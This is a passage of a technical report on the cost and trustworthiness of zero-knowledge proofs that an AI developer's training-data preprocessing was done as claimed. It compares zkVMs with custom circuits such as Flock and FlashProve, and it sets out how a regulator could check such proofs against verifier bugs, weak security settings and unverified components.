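Flock is a proof system that Ron Rothblum of Succinct developed with Benedikt Bünz and William Wang for large batches of hashes. It works with single bits instead of numbers modulo a large prime, so it can handle the AND and XOR operations inside SHA-256 directly. It also proves many independent runs of one fixed circuit, which avoids the memory checks a zkVM needs.

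On one core of an Apple M4 Max, Flock proves 42,100 SHA-256 blocks per second. Rothblum estimates that this takes about 170 times as much computation as the hashes themselves, compared with 10,000 to a million times for general-purpose zkVMs. The ratio would be higher if the hashes had been computed with the chip's special SHA-256 instructions. Flock is 8.4 times as fast as the newest version of Binius, the fastest system in the table above.

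For preprocessing 60 TB of text, switching to Flock would save only around $400 of the $108,000 total. A gigabyte of text has 15.6 million blocks, which Flock could prove in about six minutes on one core, costing 0.4 cents at 4 cents per core-hour. RISC Zero's existing precompile uses 1.06 billion cycles for the same text, which costs about 1 cent. This comparison is rough because the time per cycle varied so much in Oshitani's tests. But even free hashing would reduce the total by less than 1%, since reading and hashing the text takes only about 1.3 of the 180 cycles per byte.

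MinHash needs more hashing. With the SHA-256 precompile, this takes about 17 cycles per byte, which costs $10,000 for 60 TB. Flock could prove the same hashes for around $2,600, but the developer would then have to link Flock's proof to the zkVM's to show that the guest used the same shingles and hashes.

Rothblum describes Flock as a research prototype and doesn't recommend it for production. *flock-zorch*, a port that can run on GPUs, reproduces Flock's proofs bit for bit. Succinct is exploring how to build Flock's main ideas into SP1. For most developers, waiting for that integration makes more sense than connecting Flock and SP1 themselves.

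### FlashProve and matrix multiplication

The most impressive recent result for a purpose-built system is in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), which introduces FlashProve. A company can use FlashProve to commit to a model's weights and then prove that this model produced a particular reply. Anthropic and researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare built it and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

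FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100, according to measurements from its code repository summarized in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The comparison isn't exact, because the prover used 4-bit weights and the normal run used 8-bit ones.

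FlashProve needs about 9 milliseconds per token. A zkVM that proves 11.5 million cycles per GPU-second would need about 25 GPU-minutes, even if each of the roughly 17 billion multiply-accumulates per token took only one cycle.

Much of the difference probably comes from a mathematical shortcut that many proof systems for neural networks use in some form. Multiplying two matrices A and B with 1,000 rows and columns takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed product C, the verifier can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

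A · (B · r) = C · r

This check takes only three million multiplications and almost always catches a wrong C. A program that splits text into words or looks for a blocked term has no comparable shortcut, because it consists mainly of comparisons and table lookups, which take about as many steps to check as to perform.

Text-processing code also lacks the regularity that FlashProve relies on. A model does nearly the same sequence of operations for every token, so FlashProve can prove many requests together. It proves 111 tokens per second with 24 requests in a batch, compared with 17 for a single request. A text filter may reject one page based on its length and run ten more checks on the next, but a circuit has to include every check for both pages.

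The overhead ratio also depends on the resources ordinary execution uses. FlashProve's ratio of 72 comes from comparing one GPU program with another. Preprocessing normally runs on CPUs, so there is no reason to expect the same ratio.

FlashProve would be useful where preprocessing includes running a large model, as in the Olmo team's search for personal information. It accepts requests of up to 1,024 tokens, and proving one of that length costs about half a cent at $2 per GPU-hour. Checking a random sample of 4,603 short documents would therefore cost about $24, while checking all 15 trillion tokens of a 60 TB corpus would cost about $75 million. The developer would also have to adapt FlashProve to keep the text secret, because it hides the model's weights but is designed for users who already know the prompt.

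### Matching patterns with a circuit

Blocklists and many quality filters search text for patterns. A circuit can do this with a finite automaton, a table that gives the next state for each current state and character. In an automaton that finds the word "toxin", for example, the state can be the number of letters matched so far. Reading "a toxin" gives the states 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and state 5 means the text contains the word.

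The prover supplies the list of states, and the circuit checks each step with a lookup. For example, if the list moves from state 2 to state 3 when the text has "x", the entry (2, x, 3) must be in the table. A blocklist with thousands of terms can become one large automaton, which still needs only one lookup per byte. ZK Email, a project for proving facts about emails, has a tool called zk-regex that compiles regular expressions into circuits, so developers don't have to build these tables by hand.

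In a zkVM, the same automaton takes about seven cycles per byte to load the character, find the table entry, load the next state and continue. At 40 constraints per cycle, that is about 280 constraints per byte, compared with one lookup in the circuit.

However, a separate circuit also has to show that it searched the committed text. At 7,500 constraints for each 64-byte block, SHA-256 adds about 117 constraints per byte to both versions:

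| Work per byte | Separate circuit | zkVM with SHA-256 precompile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash the text | 117 | 117 |
| Match the patterns | About 1 | 280 |
| Total | 118 | About 400 |

The circuit's advantage therefore shrinks from nearly 300 times to a little over three times. A precompile for automata inside the zkVM would provide most of that benefit, and the later filters could use the text without hashing it again. A separate circuit looks much better if the developer accepts a less tested hash function such as Poseidon, which needs only about two constraints per byte.

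Varying document lengths are another problem for custom circuits, because shorter inputs have to be padded to a fixed length. Aptos Keyless, a system for signing in to a blockchain account with an ordinary web login, has to hash login messages inside its proof circuit. *Zero-knowledge proofs for Aptos Keyless* describes one plan to make separate versions of the circuit for different message lengths, with the lengths chosen from a histogram of real messages. Web documents vary much more in length. A pattern-matching circuit could avoid most of the padding by treating many documents as one stream and returning to state 0 at each boundary.

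Tokenizers are harder to handle with a custom circuit than blocklists are. Their splitting patterns depend on Unicode classes that contain many thousands of characters, most of which take up several bytes. Many patterns also attach the last space in a row of spaces to the next word, so the circuit has to check what follows the row. A circuit can implement all these rules, but each one makes it harder to confirm that the circuit matches the original tokenizer.

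### The choice for each stage

The estimates below are for the faster version of each step. The pattern-matching figure covers one pass over the text and is not part of the 180-cycle total.

| Step | Cycles per byte | What a circuit saves | Which changes break it | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hashing text | 1.1 | Most of the work, but the precompile already does this | A new hash function | Existing precompile |
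| N-gram scoring | 20 | Some arithmetic; the table lookups remain | A new n-gram length or model design | Ordinary code |
| Pattern matching | 7 | Nearly all the matching | New kinds of rule, but not new terms | Ordinary code; a precompile if there are many filters |
| Tokenization | 25 | Mainly the splitting | A new splitting pattern or Unicode version | Ordinary code, checking tokens from the host |
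| MinHash signatures | 130 | Probably most of the work | A new shingle or hash formula | A better algorithm, then perhaps a precompile |
| Sorting and clusters | 1 | Almost nothing | New rules for which copy to keep | Ordinary code |
| Mixing rules | 0.1 | Almost nothing | Nearly any change to the mix | Ordinary code |

Language identification shows why a circuit should not be the first thing to try. With the floating-point precompile proposed by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, which so far exists only as a design, a guest could add up the numbers for a five-letter word with up to 21,600 constraints. The integer version with stored word totals takes about 120 cycles per word, or 4,800 constraints at 40 per cycle, so reusing earlier results saves more than the precompile does. The precompile's main advantage is that a developer could prove the original floating-point classifier instead of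 switching to integers.

MinHash is the only step where a new circuit could noticeably reduce the total proving work. The prover supplies the minimum hash as a hint, and the circuit checks that one of the hashes equals it and that none is smaller. Each comparison takes a subtraction and a range check. If the hash is computed modulo the proof system's own prime, its multiplication needs only one constraint.

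But a change to the algorithm might save nearly as much. In a variant called one-permutation hashing, the program hashes each shingle once instead of 112 times. Part of the hash assigns the shingle to one of 112 slots, and the program keeps the smallest value in each slot. This should take about 19 cycles per byte (115 per word) instead of 130 per byte. The whole pipeline would then take about 70 cycles per byte, and proving 60 TB would cost $42,000 to $168,000.

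Short documents leave some slots empty, so the pipeline needs a rule for filling them. As with the 32-bit formula, the developer would also have to test the new signatures and use them for the real training data. This is much easier than designing a circuit, and tuning the compiler settings, as Gassmann and colleagues did, is even easier.

### When a precompile pays for itself

A precompile pays for itself once

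runs × saving per run > engineering cost + audit cost

Suppose two engineers spend four months on a MinHash precompile at $25,000 each per month, and an outside audit costs $100,000, for a total of $300,000. Suppose the precompile also cuts the cost of proving signatures by 90%. All these inputs are assumptions, and a developer should replace them with real quotes.

Proving the signatures for 60 TB costs $78,000 at 1 cent per billion cycles and $312,000 at 4 cents. The results are very different if the developer uses the better algorithm or proves only a sample:

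| What the developer proves | Saving per run at 1 cent | Runs to break even | Saving per run at 4 cents | Runs to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All signatures, 112 hashes per shingle | $70,000 | 5 | $281,000 | 2 |
| All signatures, one hash per shingle | $10,000 | 30 | $41,000 | 8 |
| Signatures of 4.6 million sampled documents, 112 hashes | $27 | 11,000 | $108 | 2,800 |

The second row overstates the benefit of the precompile, because most of the remaining cycles already go to SHA-256. A developer may prepare only a few large corpora each year, so 30 runs could take a decade. If only a sample is proved, a precompile would never save as much as it took to build.

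Changes to the pipeline delay or prevent breaking even. If every new run needs $100,000 of redesign and auditing, the precompile loses money at 1 cent per billion cycles, however many runs there are. At 4 cents, it still pays off on the second run. The design can avoid some of these costs by taking the seed, the number of bands and the number of hashes as inputs. Changing how the program forms or hashes shingles would still require new constraints.

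Falling proving prices also make custom circuits harder to justify. If the developer makes one proof a year and the price of proving halves each year from a starting price of 1 cent, the annual savings are $70,000, then $35,000, then $17,500. The savings never total more than $140,000, so the developer never recovers the $300,000.

Building a new precompile is easier to justify if many developers share the cost. SHA-256 precompiles exist because blockchain companies needed them, and anyone who hashes documents in a zkVM now benefits. An industry group or a regulator could likewise fund a MinHash or pattern-matching precompile, particularly if several laboratories had to prove their preprocessing each year.

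### Revising and auditing

Custom circuits can be easier to audit as well as faster. The space-counting circuit in the earlier example needs two equations per byte, which an auditor can check by hand. The correctness of the zkVM version also depends on the compiler and on the constraints for the processor and its memory. If a step is small and rarely changes, a custom circuit could leave a regulator with much less to trust.

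That advantage disappears as circuits grow. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied circuits that two widely used tools generate from neural networks. Up to 48.7% of the constraints were redundant, because each part of a circuit repeats checks that other parts already imply. Removing the redundant constraints reduced proving time by a third on average and by 72.8% in the best case.

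However, developers can easily remove too many constraints. Suppose a circuit requires x + y = 10, with both numbers between 0 and 10. Either range check is redundant, because the equation and the other check imply it. If a developer removes both, a dishonest prover can use −5 and 15. For the same reason, auditors have to examine a circuit as a whole, not just each part separately. Xue and colleagues' tool keeps track of which constraints justify each removal. Previous tools missed almost all of this redundancy, finding at most 0.4% of constraints redundant.

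With ordinary code, a regulator can read a filter in Rust, change a threshold and run the program on test documents without knowing any cryptography. The developer can use the same code to prepare the training data. A custom circuit needs a separate program to compute its inputs and intermediate values, and the developer has to keep that program, the circuit and the original filter consistent.

A zkVM also lets all its users share the work of checking its processor. A new precompile reduces this benefit because it adds constraints that perhaps nobody else has reviewed, and the regulator may need a modified verifier.

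Even developers with a working circuit may prefer to switch to a zkVM. The plans for Aptos Keyless include such a switch, and the options include Jolt and Ligero, each with a final Groth16 step. The plans also include formally verifying the zkVM, so some of the auditing work would move from the circuit to the zkVM.

### Whether AI makes circuits cheaper

If AI systems can write and check circuits, the $300,000 in the example might fall a lot. The best evidence so far is about checking. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, formally proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. Claude's work also uncovered bugs that people had missed for years. However, the libraries are ordinary software, and proving a security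 property differs from proving that a circuit matches a particular text filter.

Some evidence also comes from cryptography. Dalal considers Claude's computer-checked proofs for VEIL strong evidence that VEIL's theorems follow from their assumptions, but not a substitute for thorough peer review. FlashProve's protocol also has computer-checked proofs, but Anthropic warns that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code may not match exactly. None of these projects measured the cost of an AI-written circuit, and there appears to be no published example of one for text preprocessing.

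The audit may keep circuits expensive. If AI cut the engineering cost in the example from $200,000 to $20,000 but the audit still cost $100,000, then at 1 cent per billion cycles the precompile would break even after two runs instead of five. If the audit also fell to $10,000, the precompile would pay for itself on the first run. To audit the circuit for that little, auditors would probably need a computer-checked proof that it accepts only the results that the original code gives. The developer would still have to write the ordinary Rust version, because the proof would compare the circuit with it.

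AI can also improve the ordinary code by rewriting Python filters in Rust, searching for better compiler settings and trying algorithms that use fewer cycles. These improvements reduce what a circuit could save. If the regulator accepts a random sample, a circuit could save little anyway. At 1 cent per billion cycles, even a $30,000 precompile would then take about 1,100 runs to pay for itself.

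## Checking a proof and finding what can invalidate it

A computer can verify a zkVM proof in seconds, but the result is only useful to a regulator who has also checked what the proof is about. The full check has six steps:

1. **Rebuild the binary** from the published source, in the named container and with the same compiler settings.
2. **Compare the program identifier** of the new binary with the one the developer published. If the pipeline joins several programs, do this for each of them.
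3. **Read the source** to find out which facts the guest checks and which it simply accepts from the host.
4. **Check the public values**, meaning the roots, the settings commitment and the counts.
5. **Verify the proof** with independently obtained verifier software, using the identifier from the rebuilt binary.
6. **Check the zkVM's version** against published security advisories, and check again whenever a new advisory appears.

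### Reading the source for what it enforces

The host can give the guest any input, so the regulator should find every place where the guest reads from the host and ask what a dishonest value could do. For example, if a deduplication guest never compared the host's flags with the sorted list, the developer could drop any document and still produce a valid proof. Sigma Prime's *SP1 and zkVMs* compares such a gap to a missing constraint, the most common vulnerability in hand-written circuits.

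Counts can be wrong even when the host is honest. By default, Rust's release builds let an integer that exceeds its maximum wrap to zero without warning. A 32-bit counter holds at most about 4.29 billion, so while counting Olmo 3's 252.6 billion raw documents it would wrap 58 times and end at about 3.5 billion. Sigma Prime recommends the compiler setting `overflow-checks = true`, which stops the program when this happens. The setting does not catch a 64-bit count that the program copies into a 32-bit variable, so the code needs its own check there.

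The regulator should also check how the guest handles bad input. If a document does not match the commitment, the guest should stop without producing a proof, because the proof would be false. But if a page in the committed corpus merely contains an invalid character, stopping would make the whole shard impossible to prove, so it is better to drop such pages by a declared rule and publish the number dropped.

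### Checking the public values and running the verifier

Besides comparing the roots, the regulator should check that the proof is for the right model. A developer could resubmit last year's proof, and it would still verify. To rule this out, the guest can include the regulator's case number in the public values.

Verifier software can have bugs too. EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* describes a flaw in SP1 6.0.0 to 6.8.0 that Succinct fixed in October 2026. It affected hash-based proofs checked directly with SP1's Rust verifier, which is probably how a regulator with an ordinary computer would check them. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports that six proof systems, including Jolt and Nexus, did not always bind a proof securely to its public values. In a preprocessing proof, those values are the roots and counts that the regulator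 relies on.

A regulator can learn of some faults only from advisories. RISC Zero 2.0.0 to 2.0.2 lacked a constraint, and HackenProof's *Circuit Breaker* says that developers using those versions had no way to protect their applications. An emergency stop disabled the affected verifiers on blockchains. A regulator's own copy of the verifier has no emergency stop, so the regulator has to follow the advisories and record which version made each proof.

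### Faults in the zkVM, a library or the guest

The number of proofs that a fault puts in doubt depends on where it is.

**The zkVM.** LambdaClass's *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM* reports that LambdaClass, 3MI Labs and Aligned found missing checks in SP1 3.4.0. The missing checks cast doubt on the compressed proofs of every guest program, however carefully the program was written. Succinct's *SP1 Security Update*, by Guibas, says that the company fixed the fault in SP1 Turbo and froze access to the older blockchain verifiers.

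OpenVM's pairing library, which guests use to check some signatures and proofs, did not fully check a value supplied by the prover. Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe in *AI meets Cryptography 2* how their company's AI auditor found the fault and people then confirmed it. NIST's *CVE-2026-46669 Detail* lists version 1.6.0 as the fix. The fault affected only guests that used this library, so a guest that just filters text would have been safe from it.

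**The guest program.** In 2026, Google used SP1 to prove how few resources a secret quantum circuit needed to attack a common type of encryption key. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* reports that the guest parsed the host's data without checking it and omitted other input checks. These flaws put the proved resource figures in doubt until Google patched the program, but they did not affect Google's scientific claims.

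Google's case is the closest to preprocessing, and the one an automatic check is least likely to catch. Trail of Bits produced a false proof that had the same verification key as Google's and passed the same verifier, so only someone who read or tested the guest could have found the problem.

| Fault in | Proofs in doubt | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The zkVM | Those from the affected versions, whatever the guest | Upgrade the zkVM and prove again |
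| A library | Those whose guest uses the faulty function | Update the library, publish the new identifier and prove again |
| The guest | Those from that guest, on any zkVM | Correct the source, publish the new identifier and prove again |

If the guest program had a fault, an honest developer who reruns the corrected version would often get the same R_out. If R_out changes, the fault affected the data, and the regulator has to ask whether the developer trained on the wrong documents.

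Companies disagree about how far a zkVM should protect against faults in the guest program. LambdaClass' earlier report, *The future of ZK is in RISC-V zkVMs*, showed that a guest with an unsafe memory write could produce a false result in SP1. Succinct replied that a proof is meaningless if the guest is corrupt, though it later added checks. LambdaClass objected that a developer might not notice such code in a large program with many dependencies. Code4rena's *SP1 Bug Bounty* pays people to report faults in SP1 but excludes faults in users' own programs. A preprocessing guest would therefore need its own audit or bounty.

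### Protecting a preprocessing guest

**The guest should validate everything it receives from the host**, including the length of each document, the range of each score and position, and the number of items in each list. Trail of Bits presumes that Google left out checks to save cycles, but leaving them out of preprocessing would save little. At 180 cycles per byte, a 5,000-byte document takes 900,000 cycles, so a check of 100 cycles adds about 0.01%.

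Preprocessing code should avoid Rust functions that assume text is valid instead of checking it. These functions can only be called inside a block marked `unsafe`. Checking the text might take two to five cycles per byte, which would add 1% to 3% to the total cycle count. A developer can forbid `unsafe` blocks in its own code with a single line, but that line does not cover outside libraries, so an auditor has to search those separately.

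**Test on known documents.** The regulator can prepare pages with known correct results and run them through the rebuilt guest without generating proofs. The test pages should include a blocked word in capitals, a non-English page, an empty file, two near-duplicates and a very long run of one letter. The developer should not see them in advance. Malformed files are also worth including, because Google's program worked correctly on honest input.

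A regulator can require proofs from two independent zkVMs, such as RISC Zero and OpenVM. The developer compiles the same source for both, and the two proofs must have the same roots and counts. To cheat through the proof system, the developer would then need a usable fault in each zkVM. Using two zkVMs doesn't help with a fault in the guest program, because both run the same source.

zkVMs can share weaknesses, though. OtterSec found the same type of mistake in six systems, and one of the faults that Succinct fixed in SP1 Turbo came from Plonky3, an outside library. The regulator should therefore prefer two zkVMs with little code in common.

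A second full proof would double the cost, so the second prover could instead cover all of the sorting and mixing but only a random sample of documents for the other steps. By the earlier estimates, that would cost less than $3,000 for 60 TB.

The developer should keep the exact committed documents, settings and secret random values, because it can't redo a proof without them if an advisory puts the proof in doubt. At a typical cloud price of about $20 per terabyte per month, storing 60 TB costs $1,200 a month, and storing the raw crawl, at up to 1,260 TB, would cost up to about $25,000 a month. Archive storage is much cheaper. The developer may also have a legal duty to delete some documents, so it should agree with the regulator in advance on how to handle the missing documents.

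Old proofs are worth keeping because they can be checked again after a verifier is fixed. LambdaClass notes that an updated verifier could test whether any stored proofs had exploited the SP1 flaw. Rechecking them takes far less work than proving everything again.

### What a security level in bits means

Even if a proof system has no bugs, an attacker could still forge a proof with a very large amount of computation. At a security level of n bits, the attacker needs about 2ⁿ attempts to have a good chance of succeeding.

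AI developers have unusual amounts of computing power, so their training runs are a useful comparison. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or 2⁸⁵, to train Llama 3.1 405B. If each forgery attempt takes about 1,000 operations, the comparison looks like this:

| Security level | Operations to forge a proof | Equivalent number of training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 bits | 2⁹⁰ | About 30 |
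| 100 bits | 2¹¹⁰ | About 34 million |
| 128 bits | 2¹³⁸ | About 9 quadrillion |

At 80 bits of security, forging a proof would take far more computation than honest proving, but a very large company could conceivably do it. At 100 bits, forgery looks infeasible even for such a company.

The advertised level of a hash-based proof depends on three assumptions:

- Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. Otherwise, the prover could change the trace after committing to it.
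- The hash function's output is unpredictable, because the prover uses it to get the random numbers for the tests.
- The tests catch a bad commitment as often as the designers expect.

The last assumption has caused trouble recently. Suppose that each spot check catches a bad commitment with probability 3/4. Fifty checks would all miss it with probability (1/4)⁵⁰, or 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which gives 100 bits of security. If mathematicians can only prove that each check catches it with probability 1/2, the same 50 checks give 50 provable bits, and the prover needs 100 checks to get back to 100.

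Many zkVMs used the more optimistic security figures, which rest on conjectures. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) reports that researchers have disproved some of these conjectures, so an advertised 100 bits of security might be only 80. The Ethereum Foundation therefore asked zkVM teams for 100 bits of provable security by the end of May 2026 and 128 by the end of the year. *zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) also sets requirements for a document in which each team explains its architecture, and the last milestone includes a security proof for that architecture. *Formally Verifying the OpenVM RISC-V Extension* (Sun, 2026) reports that OpenVM 1.5.0 has 100 bits of provable security.

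More checks make a proof larger. The Ethereum Foundation wants proofs of at most 300 KiB because they have to spread quickly across Ethereum's network. A regulator that receives a few proofs a year can accept several megabytes, so it has no reason to accept weaker security to get a smaller proof.

### Why short elliptic-curve proofs age faster

The Ethereum Foundation's warning of December 6, 2026 covers BN254, the elliptic curve used in the final Groth16 step. According to Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*, the Foundation said to treat the curve as insecure. A Groth16 proof on that curve is therefore no longer good evidence by itself.

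The warning came a day after Anthropic and OpenAI announced that research with unreleased models had found weaknesses in some internet security systems. The companies are withholding the methods. If the BN254 curve is affected, two companies that a regulator might ask for preprocessing proofs may know how to attack it.

Moving to another curve might not help for long. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, citing unverified rumours, said that BLS12-381, the curve Ethereum's validators use, was also "no longer comfortably safe". Large quantum computers would break both curves. 品傳媒's *以太坊leanVM完成形式化驗證 後量子轉型目標提前至2028年底* (2026) notes that the US standards agency, NIST, recommends phasing out a common elliptic-curve signature by 2030 and banning it by 2035.

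Hash functions have less mathematical structure to attack than elliptic curves, and known quantum methods speed up the search for collisions only moderately, which longer outputs can offset. If a conjecture behind a hash-based proof fails, the proof usually loses some bits of security, whereas a practical attack on an elliptic curve puts every proof that uses it in doubt. Because hash-based proofs can still become less secure as new results appear, the regulator should store the security settings with each proof and recalculate its security level when they do.

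This leaves few good choices for a developer with a secret corpus. SP1 and Jolt still need elliptic curves for zero knowledge, so RISC Zero's succinct receipts are the main alternative, even though their secrecy is unproved. An SP1 user could also give the regulator a hash-based proof in confidence, which might leak something about the corpus, but only to the regulator.

Older Groth16 proofs still have some value. If a regulator received and logged one several years ago, the developer could have forged it only by knowing of a weakness at the time. A proof without a reliable date doesn't provide this assurance.

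### What audits and formal verification cover in 2026

Trail of Bits argues that zero-knowledge systems move trust to programming languages, compilers and proof systems rather than removing it. Audits reduce the risk of faults in these components but regularly miss some. One of the faults that Succinct fixed in SP1 Turbo was in code that two outside firms had audited.

Automated tools find some of what people miss. One kind tests whether a circuit allows only one output for each input, since a circuit that allows two lets a dishonest prover choose between them. Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 with Picus* describes using one such tool, Picus, on SP1. Veridise (2026) audited Airbender with Picus and fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs. The audit found faults in how Airbender decoded instructions and accessed memory.

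zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* describes a tool that runs the same program on several zkVMs and a reference simulator and looks for differences. It found seven bugs in SP1, OpenVM and another zkVM, Pico. None of them allowed a false proof. Some prevented a zkVM from proving a valid program, which for preprocessing could mean a shard that an honest developer cannot prove.

Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that software matches its specification for every possible input. The Ethereum Foundation has a $20 million project to do this for zkVMs. According to zkSecurity, the project aims for bug-free systems by 2027. So far, the work on general-purpose zkVMs mostly covers the rules for individual instructions.

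Succinct announced in October 2025 that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified all 62 core instructions of SP1. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, found complete and correct proofs for 51 of them. An AI-assisted review for the Ethereum Foundation found one proof whose assumptions contradicted each other, so that proof established nothing. Other proofs were unfinished or used the wrong specification. These gaps do not show that the instructions are faulty. The loop that counts spaces uses instructions for addition, branching and loading a byte. The proofs for addition and branching were complete, but the proof for loading a byte was not.

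The SP1 proofs also consider one instruction at a time and assume that memory is consistent. Sun reports that the verification of OpenVM covers all 45 instructions of its 32-bit core and proves memory consistency as well:

| Part | SP1, as reviewed in May 2026 | OpenVM, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual instructions | 51 of 62 | 45 of 45 |
| Memory consistency | Assumed | Proved |
| SHA-256 precompile | Not covered | Not covered |
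| Verifier software | Not covered | Not covered |
| Compiler and guest program | Not covered | Not covered |

Omitting the SHA-256 precompile matters for preprocessing because that precompile computes the roots on which the whole claim depends. The OpenVM work did not cover guest libraries either, so the pairing fault remained in version 1.5.0, released alongside the verification.

Work on the gaps continues. Reservoir's *SP1 Lean* describes a newer set of proofs about the constraints that SP1's code actually enforces, and Nethermind's *From CertiPlonk to zkVMs* extends the OpenVM approach to Pico. In an interview published by Veridise, the Ethereum Foundation's verification lead describes plans to verify the verifiers themselves, because critical bugs have appeared where the code of proof systems departed from the theory.

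The most complete verification result is for leanVM, a very small zkVM for combining digital signatures. 品傳媒 reports that Ethereum Foundation researcher Justin Drake announced its end-to-end verification in November 2026. leanVM is too specialized for a text pipeline, and no general-purpose RISC-V zkVM appears to have been verified end to end.

A developer could also formally verify the preprocessing guest, but as Dalal points out, people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. That is manageable for a short rule, such as "no output document contains a listed term". A complete specification of a tokenizer, including its splitting pattern and Unicode tables, could be almost as hard to review as the code.
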